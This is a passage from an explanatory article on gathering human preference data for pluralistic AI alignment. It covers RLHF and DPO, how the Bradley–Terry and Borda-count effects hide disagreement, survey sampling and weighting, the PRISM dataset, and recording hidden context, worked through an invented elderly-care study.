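# Collecting context-dependent human preference data for training pluralistic AI models

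## What preference data are and what pluralistic training needs from them

Preference data are records of how people choose, rank or rate model answers, along with any reasons and background details they give. Developers use them late in training a chat model, once it can predict text and follow instructions, to move it towards answers people like and away from answers they like less. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good answer or give one a calibrated score.

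On many questions, people don't share even a rough ranking of answers, but standard training on these records assumes that they do. Some researchers therefore work on pluralistic models, which represent or adapt to the differing preferences of many people instead of following one average preference. Developers need data that show who prefers what, in which situation and why to train such models.

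Consider an invented project. Its organisers recruit 1,200 people in two countries, 600 in each, and ask each of them for 20 judgments on a model's answers to questions about caring for an elderly parent, which makes 24,000 judgments in all. In one prompt a woman writes that her father is 84, has fallen twice this winter and wants to stay in his own house. Answer A explains how to arrange visiting carers and a fall alarm. Answer B advises her to look at residential homes now, before the next fall. Neither answer contains a mistake, so a participant who picks one is expressing a view about how to treat a father. (All of the project's figures are invented too.)

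### From a choice to a tuned model

Developers usually train a language model on people's choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes. They start with a model already fine-tuned on good examples of the task, generate two answers to each prompt, and ask people to choose between them. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The developers use these records to train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is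 needed because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to its training data, and because without it the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, connects choices to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function, σ, of the difference:

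P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026), and a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

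Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets from the same records to a tuned model without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result. The language model that best trades reward against drift gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one; β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned round, the result expresses the score of any answer as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt compete, that term cancels. A developer can therefore put the probabilities where the scores stood and train the language model directly on the choices, by minimising the average of

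−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the reinforcement-learning route for summarisation, dialogue and control of sentiment. A collector of pluralistic data gains little from the switch, since both routes in their usual form depend on the Bradley–Terry formula.

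### What becomes of a 60/40 split

Suppose that all 1,200 participants in the invented project judge the two answers about the father, and 720 of them (60 per cent) choose A. Write g for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is −0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln σ(−g), and its slope is σ(g) − 0.6. The loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.6, at g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that if some set of scores can reproduce the share of choices for every pair, Bradley–Terry training recovers those shares, given enough data. If no set of scores can, training finds the closest fit the formula allows.

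Very different groups of people could produce a gap of 0.41, with 720 of the 1,200 choosing A. All 1,200 might lean slightly toward A, each choosing it six times out of ten. Or 720 might always keep the father at home and 480 might always look for a residential home. Or only 240 might have a preference, all for A, while the other 960 see no difference between the two answers and click at random, 480 each way.

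Pooled, anonymous choices cannot distinguish these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices of this kind determine a group's average lean, but not how much lasting disagreement it contains or how many of its members have no preference. Recruiting more participants does not help, because the cases produce exactly the same distribution of choices. Each case needs a different response: averaging out the noise where individuals waver, personalising where the split lasts, and asking further questions where many people are indifferent. The paper's experiments use synthetic data built to match its theorems, so the argument depends on the proof. The proof assumes that indifferent people split evenly, which if anything favours pooled data, because if they tend to click on the first answer shown, even the average lean becomes unreliable. Distinguishing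 the cases requires repeat answers from the same person and an option to abstain.

Tuning can then reduce the minority answer's share further. By the result behind DPO, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned model gives them 60/40 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model rarely gives the advice that 480 people preferred.

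Pooled choices also hide how much people care. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader who judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, 1.33 against 1, but DPO ranks the medium one first. With mixed preferences, DPO orders answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer wins against the alternatives in the data. The medium summary wins because two of the three types prefer it to the long one and two prefer it to the short one, though only by 1 point each time.

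The researchers found the same with real opinions, using a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans whether they would consider an electric car. The Borda winner was an option that no political group ranked first, and a modest change in how often each option came up produced a different winner. The researchers had to infer each group's strength of feeling from its answer shares, so the example is more an illustration than a measurement. The Borda result may be acceptable to someone who thinks every person's choice should count once, however strongly felt, but Shirali and colleagues argue for the average across types of user instead. That average can't be computed from anonymous choices, although pairing each judgment with another by the same user is enough for a partial correction.

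*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) starts from a related proof that, with one comparison per user, even an unlimited number of users can be too few to find the option with the highest average value. For example, suppose 70 per cent of people score A one point above B, and 30 per cent score B three points above A. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, although B's average score is 0.2 points higher. Large collections come close to having one comparison per user. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

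Many datasets leave out what little information was collected about individual annotators. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into one. They cite an analysis of two datasets with several labels per item, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. HelpSteer2's creators first released only the mean of its annotators' scores and later released the individual scores.

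### Three kinds of pluralism, three kinds of data

A dataset for pluralistic training must at least keep each person's answers separate. What else it needs depends on how the model should handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of pluralism that the field still uses, and a 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, sorts methods by them.

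An Overton-pluralistic model covers the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked about the father who falls, such a model would present home care, a residential home and any other option people seriously defend.

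Training a model to present the range of defensible positions requires data that list those positions and record who proposed each one and who found it defensible. How many people hold each position is less important. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes two measures: coverage, the fraction of human-supported positions that the model mentions, and validity, the fraction of the model's positions that people support. If people defend five positions and the model lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 80 per cent and its validity 50 per cent. Without the validity score, a model could look more pluralistic just by adding views that hardly anyone holds. Asking participants to choose between two answers provides almost none of these data, because they cannot pick a position that neither answer contains.

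Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully. If a model is told that a family considers caring for elderly parents the children's duty, it should give advice that fits that conviction. To link people's choices to such perspectives, the data must record each judgment with the values, role or group the developer wants to steer by. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far the model's answers are from the named group's real answers before and after the instruction, and counting only a reduction in that distance as success, since the output can change without moving closer to the group's answers. They also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents a difference there is reproducing a stereotype.

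A distributionally pluralistic model matches how common each view is in a population. If 60 per cent of the population would advise home care, the model should give that advice in about 60 per cent of its answers. Training such a model requires data on the share of people who give each answer, from a representative sample large enough to include rare answers. A single summary score can hide the loss of a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.1, but the model leaves out the answer that 10 per cent of the group chose.

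Some evidence suggests that ordinary tuning damages this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from survey answers in several countries, before and after tuning, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma. The models are old and small, and the tuned versions differ from the originals in more than preference training, so the comparison does not show that preference data alone caused the increase. Sorensen's later *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) also found that instruction tuning made models worse at matching distributions, and harder to steer.

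Evaluations already treat the three abilities separately. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) used different tasks to test whether answers covered the values relevant to a situation, whether models could be steered, and whether they matched survey distributions. *VITAL* (2025), a health benchmark, scores steering by accuracy and distributions by Jensen–Shannon distance. One answer cannot always serve every aim, because a reply that lists all the defensible options does not show how many people favor each.

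### Naming the people the data stand for

The reference population, the people whose preferences the data are meant to represent, belongs in any claim of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani show what can go wrong without it. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options, and the model gets both groups backwards:

| | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
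| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the total exactly but misses each group's figure by 60 percentage points. The figures are hypothetical, but any pooled score can hide errors in this way. In the invented elderly-care project, the groups could be the two countries, with 480 of 600 people choosing home care in one and 120 of 600 in the other. A model that swapped the two countries' rates would recommend home care in the wrong country and still get a perfect pooled score.

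Even the total depends on which population it describes. Suppose the first country has four times as many adults as the second. In the project's sample, with 600 people from each country, support for home care is 50 per cent. Among all adults in both countries, it is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68 per cent.

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found that only 29 stated both a kind of pluralism and a human reference grounded in data. Some of the 29 studied several combinations of the two, for a total of 38, of which 4 concerned Overton pluralism, 16 steerable and 18 distributional. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey and advise collectors to define the target population before they recruit. Sorensen and colleagues ask who that population would be for a general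 assistant with users everywhere, but leave the question open.

The organisers of the invented project have an easier case because they name two reference populations, the adults of each country, and plan to report on each separately. Every record holds a code for the participant, the country, the prompt, both answers and the choice, along with facts the choice may depend on, such as whether the father lives alone. With a sound sample, these records could support claims about how opinion divides in each country and how well a model follows an instruction to answer for one of them. They would not support a claim to cover the range of views on the father's case, because participants could not choose to have him move in with his daughter, which neither answer proposes.

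## Choosing whose preferences to collect and how many people to ask

The organisers of the hypothetical project can recruit 600 adults in each of two countries. Whom they recruit and how many people judge each prompt will affect what they can conclude from the 24,000 judgments.

The reference population should follow from what the model is for. All adults would suit a public advice service. A tool for people who already look after a parent needs the views of family carers, and a general sample contains few of them. If one adult in ten is a carer, 600 adults include about 60. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

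±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a simple random sample of 600 people and 13 for a sample of 60. Organisers who want to represent carers' preferences should therefore recruit enough carers from the start.

Organisers face a similar choice when dividing the 1,200 places between the two countries. If the first country has four times as many adults as the second, a proportional split gives them 960 and 240 places, with margins of error of about 3 and 6 points. Equal groups of 600 give a margin of 4 points in each country, which suits organisers who plan to report on each country separately.

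### The argument for borrowing from survey research

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that people who collect training data should use the methods of survey research. Choosing between two model answers is much like filling in an opinion questionnaire, and survey researchers have studied for decades how questionnaire responses go wrong. Both kinds of data need to capture each person's real judgment and come from people who represent the relevant population.

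The second requirement fails through selection bias, when whatever makes people willing to take part also affects their answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. She is more likely than others to accept a job labelling photographs of possible violations, and to see violations in them. In the invented project, people who keep a parent at home might be more willing to join a study of elderly care and more likely to choose home care, in which case a sample of six hundred of them would give a precise estimate of the wrong population's views.

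The three authors concede that training data serve a different purpose from a poll. A pollster estimates a share for each question, while a model learns patterns across many examples, so the people who judge any one prompt need not mirror the population as long as the dataset as a whole does. This helps developers of steerable models more than developers of distributional models, who need the shares themselves.

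They consider three remedies: recruiting more widely, training labellers to judge more similarly, and weighting the results. Training labellers to agree would remove the differences that pluralistic data are meant to record, so the remaining options are wider recruitment and weighting.

### Where to find participants

| Source | How people come to take part | Main costs | What the organisers can claim |
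|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel | Organisers invite people drawn at random from a population | Invitations, reminders and incentives; usually the dearest per person | Shares in the population with a margin of error, if refusals do not distort them |
| Quota sample | Organisers accept volunteers until each group has its set number | Pay, plus the effort of filling rare groups | Shares in the population, if volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group |
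| Opt-in pool without quotas | Members pick the task themselves | Pay and the pool's fee | How this pool's members judge |
| Data-labelling firm | The firm assigns its own workers | A contract price; a few workers can make many judgments | How these workers apply the instructions |

Some influential early preference datasets came from very few people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the participants behind several of them. For one early assistant, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had 40 labellers, 19 of whom gave information about themselves. About four of those 19 lived in the Philippines and about four in Bangladesh (22 per cent each).

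Few projects publish what they paid participants. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from Prolific, an online opt-in pool, at £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They put total pay for participants at about £14,850, or £9.90 a person. At the same hourly rate, the invented project would pay its participants £10,800, or 45 pence a judgment, if the 20 judgments and a background questionnaire took an hour.

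A random panel costs more per person but can be worth it. Suppose support for home care is 5 percentage points higher among one country's volunteers than among its adults in general. With 600 volunteers, chance adds a standard error of about 2 points, so the typical error is √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 points. An unbiased random sample reaches the same accuracy with 86 people, so the organisers could pay seven times as much per person for the same total cost. Recruiting 6,000 volunteers instead of 600 would hardly help, because the typical error would still be about 5 points.

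If the bias were only 1 point, a random sample would need about 480 people to match the 600 volunteers. Organisers rarely know the bias in advance, and a random sample has some bias of its own because some people refuse to take part. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge that representative survey samples are increasingly hard to recruit. A sample of 86 would also include only about 13 members of a minority that makes up 15 per cent of the population, which is too few to describe their views.

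Pay affects both the budget and who joins. A flat hourly rate attracts people who find it worth their time, and the same rate can be generous in one country and poor in another. Paying per judgment rewards rushing. Organisers can offer more to groups whose quotas fill slowly, though people who join for the higher rate may still differ from those who don't. In a December talk, Eckman (2025) advised collectors to recruit many diverse labellers and pay them adequately.

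### Quotas, weights and the effective sample size

Quotas set the make-up of a sample before collection, and weights adjust it afterwards. A person's simplest weight is their group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample.

Suppose people over 65 make up 25 per cent of adults in the first country of the invented project, but only 60 of its 600 participants. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each of the other 540 gets 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. Suppose the 480 participants who chose home care for the father include 30 people over 65 and 450 younger people. Support for home care is then 50 per cent among the older participants and 83 per cent among the rest, and weighting lowers the country's overall figure from 80 to 75 per cent.

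The adjustment makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 60 people. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. Here the weights add up to 600 and their squares to 750, so the effective size is 360,000/750, or 480. The 600 participants give about the precision of 480 equally weighted ones. If only 12 of the 600 were over 65, each would need a weight of 12.5 and the effective size would fall to 162. A quota that brings in more older people at the start avoids most of that loss.

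Neither method corrects for a trait that nobody recorded. If people who have cared for a parent are more willing to join and more in favour of home care, matching the sample on age and sex leaves most of the bias in place. The organisers should ask about caring experience and look for a reliable population figure to use for weighting. Weights also depend on truthful answers, and some crowd workers misstate their background to protect their privacy.

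It's less clear how to use weights in training. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple method of copying under-represented people's judgments until the groups have the right proportions. They simulated a population with equal numbers of more and less sensitive people, using real judgments of whether each of 3,000 tweets was offensive. A balanced training set had six judgments per tweet from each group. Two unbalanced sets had three per tweet from the more sensitive group and either six or nine from the less sensitive group. They made the corrected set from the unbalanced set with six, by copying the more sensitive group's three judgments so that each group had six.

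The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the tweets. With unbalanced data, its predicted probabilities were further from the real shares of people who found a tweet offensive when the two groups' judgments differed more. With the copied judgments, its errors stayed close to those from balanced data. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question hardly differed between the training sets. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not help on the full set of tweets, but there were signs of improvement on tweets the original annotators had disagreed about.

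The simulation's conditions favoured weighting because the researchers knew exactly which trait caused the disagreement and how common it was. Copying records also adds no new opinions, so if the three sensitive people are unusual, the model trains on their unusual opinions twice. A developer could instead multiply each record's loss by its participant's weight, but this has the same limitation. In a 2025 keynote, Eckman listed both the use of weights in training and the choice of population to weight to as topics for further research. Modellers often leave out weights that already exist. Oh (2026) makes this complaint in *Survey-aware Machine Learning* about models trained on large health surveys, whose weights and sampling details come with the data.

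### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023 to find out how much the choice of participants matters. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They first completed a survey about their background, values and use of language models, and wrote a few sentences on how a model should behave. They also rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them.

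Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to language models. The researchers asked each to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Participants wrote the opening message themselves, and up to four models answered it. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the participant to rate. At the end, participants rated specific qualities of the model they preferred and commented on the conversation.

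The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a pseudonymous profile of the person who rated it. Linking ratings to profiles showed that the qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the qualities they rated highly in conversation. The researchers suggest that the models, the topics or the task design may partly explain the weak correlation.

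#### Building the sample

Prolific's membership made worldwide recruitment difficult. Members were eligible if they spoke fluent English and lived in their country of birth. About 70 per cent of those eligible were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 recruitment studies, nearly all of which recruited from only one country, and capped the number of participants in each so that the countries with the most active members would not fill the sample.

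For the US and the UK, the study bought samples that Prolific matched to simplified census figures on age, sex and ethnicity. The final samples had 386 participants in the US and 341 in the UK. Prolific matched each trait separately, not in combination, and it gives places that stay empty too long to people from other groups. Attacks on the study's website also interrupted some participants, who came back after others had taken their places.

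The researchers later compared the samples with census data and dropped people from over-represented groups. This left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, with some groups' shares still differing from the census by as much as 7 percentage points. Some combinations of traits were too rare to match. For example, a sample of 300 in proportion to the census would include an average of 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. In their preprint, *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024), Kirk and colleagues do not claim full statistical representativeness, because the samples are small and contain only digital workers.

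#### How the participants changed the result

The researchers compared the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each type of conversation. They ranked the models by how often each beat the others. When they repeatedly sampled 100 people at random, the order of the top ten models changed a great deal between samples.

The ranking also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, and groups of 100 produced unstable rankings, so part of these shifts is probably due to chance. The ranking also varied by subject matter. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

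Participants from different groups raised somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. A regional ranking therefore partly reflects what people there asked about. But different people often asked nearly the same thing and still disagreed about the answers.

A further experiment tested the effect of letting a small group choose a model for everyone. The researchers drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US and UK samples, along with groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited the whole sample and subgroups within it.

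Smaller groups more often picked a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to make slightly better choices for the whole sample than mixed groups, but worse ones for non-white participants, a loss not visible in the average. Even the most popular model in the US was people's first choice in only 45 per cent of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

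This is good evidence that the choice of participants can change which finished model looks best. It is weaker evidence about how that choice affects training, because Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. The 21 models date from 2023, so their ranking is only of historical interest.

PRISM's sample is also skewed, although it covers 75 countries. People born in the US or the UK make up 42 per cent of participants, and 94 per cent of those born in the Middle East come from Israel. Almost two thirds of participants are white, 59 per cent have a degree and 7 per cent are 65 or older. About 99 per cent of the text is in English, whereas later collections such as Community Alignment include data in several languages.

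### Many prompts or many judgments per prompt

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the data cover a wide range of subjects but usually contain only one person's view of any given answer. They can't show how opinions on that answer differ. In DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, many people rated each conversation. According to the PRISM preprint, one part of DICES has 70 ratings per conversation from people in the US and India, and the other has 120 from a US sample balanced by gender, ethnicity and age.

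The hypothetical project could use its 24,000 judgments in either way. The table shows the options for each country, with 95 per cent margins of error in percentage points, assuming answers are evenly split.

| Prompts | Judgments per prompt in each country | Margin for the country | Judgments from a 15% minority | Margin for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | ±15 | 6 | ±40 (very rough) |
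| 100 | 120 | ±9 | 18 | ±23 |
| 20 | 600 | ±4 | 90 | ±10 |

A 60/40 split in one country can't be distinguished from an even split with 300 prompts, but it can with 100. Even with 100 prompts, the minority has only 18 judgments, so if those split evenly, its real support for an answer could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. Comparing the two countries requires still more judgments, because the margin of error for a difference between two equal-sized groups is about 1.4 times the margin for one group. These figures assume random sampling and equal weights, so they don't account for selection bias.

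One remedy is to recruit more people from the minority. If they made up 300 of a country's 600 participants, each of 100 prompts would get 60 of their judgments, and their margin of error would fall from 23 points to 13. To describe the country as a whole, the organisers would weight the minority down to 15 per cent. This would reduce the effective sample size from 600 to about 400 and raise the country's margin of error on each prompt from 9 points to 11. That loss of precision seems acceptable for a project meant to record disagreement.

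A developer training a reward model may still prefer 300 prompts, because the model has to score answers to questions that nobody in the study judged, and examples from many situations help it do so. Errors on individual prompts also matter less when training combines hundreds of prompts. But checking whether a model reproduces the division of opinion on a given question requires many judgments of that question.

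The project could do some of both. If every participant judged the same 5 prompts plus 15 drawn at random from another 300, the shared prompts would have margins of error of 4 points in each country. The other prompts would each get 30 judgments per country, with margins of about 18 points.

If 600 people in one country each give 20 judgments, pooling them across prompts yields 12,000 judgments, but these provide less information than one judgment from each of 12,000 people. Someone who favours home care in one case will probably favour it in the next, so their second judgment adds less information than one from a new person. A standard correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. Assuming a correlation of 0.2, the 12,000 judgments provide about as much information as 2,500 independent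 ones.

### Whether the extra cost is justified

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter themselves doubt that random recruitment will work for labelling, because many people have no interest in producing data for AI models. Their position paper offers many of its claims as hypotheses for others to test. The simulation with tweets supports part of the argument, but it used invented groups and a small classifier. Neither paper compares a chat model trained on a random sample's preferences with one trained on volunteers' preferences. A developer would want that comparison before paying for a random sample.

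In the simulation, an unbalanced sample of participants hardly changed how often the classifier gave the right yes-or-no answer, but it did distort the shares of people giving each answer. This suggests that a more balanced sample may help a developer little if they only want the most popular answer, but more if they are training a distributional model, which aims to reproduce those shares.

Simulated participants might make preference data cheaper to collect. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) combines language models' answers to survey questions with a small number of human ones. The researchers report that as few as 100 human responses, about 1 per cent of a full survey, were enough to keep bias within 5 per cent in estimates for a population and its subgroups. They warn that uncorrected simulations can distort the estimates. Their method estimates how opinion divides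 on a question, but a pluralistic model may also need records of who prefers which answer and why.

Interest in survey methods has nevertheless spread to the companies that supply participants. In May 2026, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and two survey researchers taught a course called *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* at the American Association for Public Opinion Research conference. Prolific has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to an opt-in pool.

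Some of Eckman, Plank and Kreuter's recommendations take little effort, such as publishing the instructions, the wording of the questions and information about the people who answered. For the invented project, a sensible compromise would be an opt-in pool with quotas for age, sex and caring experience, plus a random sample of 100 adults in each country who judge the shared prompts. On a single prompt, comparing the two groups would reveal a gap of about 11 percentage points or more between volunteers and the population, but could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

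## Recording the situation in which a preference holds

Two participants in the invented project may disagree about the father who falls because they want different things for him, or because they imagine his situation differently. The prompt gives only his age, his falls and his wish to stay in his own house, so one participant may imagine a man with a clear mind who slipped on ice, while the other imagines a man with dementia who gets up at night. The project records their choices but not what they imagined.

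Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many comparisons, perhaps most, have this gap. They use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it should apply under all conceivable circumstances and non-basic otherwise. The choice between visiting carers and a residential home is non-basic, because one more fact about the father can reverse it. Such facts are of several kinds:

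| Kind of context | Example in the father's case | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | His daughter, the father himself or a nurse | The asker's role and relevant knowledge |
| Purpose | Deciding this week, or preparing for a family talk | What the asker will use the answer for |
| Circumstances | Whether he lives alone, his memory, the family's money | Each fact, in its own field |
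| Earlier turns | The daughter has already written that he sent a carer away | The whole conversation so far |
| Criterion | Most useful to the daughter, or most respectful of his wishes | The exact question put to participants |

The participant judging an answer is often not the person who asked the question. A 30-year-old who has never cared for anyone may judge an answer meant for a 58-year-old daughter caring for a parent, so researchers must record information about the two people separately.

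Earlier turns in a conversation can greatly change how people judge a reply. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd workers rated the relevance and usefulness of a system's replies after seeing different amounts of the preceding dialogue. Seeing more dialogue tended to make the workers agree more with one another, but it also changed their ratings. In one comparison, ratings made with no earlier dialogue matched those made with the longest history only about 15 per cent of the time.

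Pitis and colleagues, citing two earlier evaluation projects, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, say that annotators agree on about 65 per cent of ordinary comparisons. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen people would agree 65 per cent of the time if every pair of answers split the population about 77 to 23. We can't tell from this figure how much of the disagreement comes from missing context.

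*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added synthetic follow-up questions and answers to vague queries, so that everyone judging a query had the same details. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases a different model won. If agreement started at 65 per cent, it would rise to between 68 and 75 per cent. Much of the disagreement would remain, and some of it would come from the differences in values that pluralistic training needs.

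### What pooled scores do with a missing fact

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate. DPO also ranks answers this way when trained on mixed preferences.

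Suppose participants in the invented project also see answer C, in which the father moves in with his daughter. The 55 per cent who imagine a clear-minded father rank visiting carers (A) first, a residential home (B) second and C third. The 45 per cent who imagine dementia rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
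| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although the same majority prefers A to both B and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which does not always choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the actual win rates. With the figures above, the fitted scores predict that B would beat A about 63 per cent of the time, although only 45 per cent of participants chose B.

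If the project had recorded the mental condition each participant imagined the father to be in, the disagreement would have disappeared. Everyone who imagined him with a clear mind chose A over B, and everyone who imagined him with dementia chose B over A. A reward model given his condition could score A highest in the first case and B highest in the second.

Borda count also gives participants a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 per cent who favour A claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average win rate would fall to 45 per cent and C's would rise to 50, so A would win with its 55 per cent.

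The proof assumes unlimited data, a freely adjustable score for each answer, and an equal chance of each pair of answers coming up. The last assumption matters in practice because if the project never showed B against C, A would get the highest score by winning both remaining comparisons.

In an example from the paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Because the votes don't record users' income, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly suits the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

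Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, to test what happens when a reward model isn't told which criterion raters used. For half of the dataset's comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on both. Each model then scored pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52 per cent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4 per cent, and the combined one in 25 per cent. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which ordinary answers people found more helpful. Storing the criterion with each comparison would let a developer train on both halves without confusing the two criteria.

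The researchers also propose a way to detect a missing fact. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores, and a statistic called r² estimates how much of the variation in scores the answers explain. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A low value can be a sign that a fact is missing, but it doesn't identify the fact or recover it for records already collected.

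### Settling the situation before judging

Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the reward model's task into two steps. The model first takes the context it is given or infers one from the prompt, then scores the answers within that context. This lets a developer see whether a wrong score comes from inferring the wrong context or from misjudging the answers within it.

They prove a limit on the total error. Write z for a possible situation, p(z) for its probability given the prompt, and Δ(z) for the true difference between the two answers' scores in that situation. A hat marks the model's estimate. The error in the overall score difference is at most

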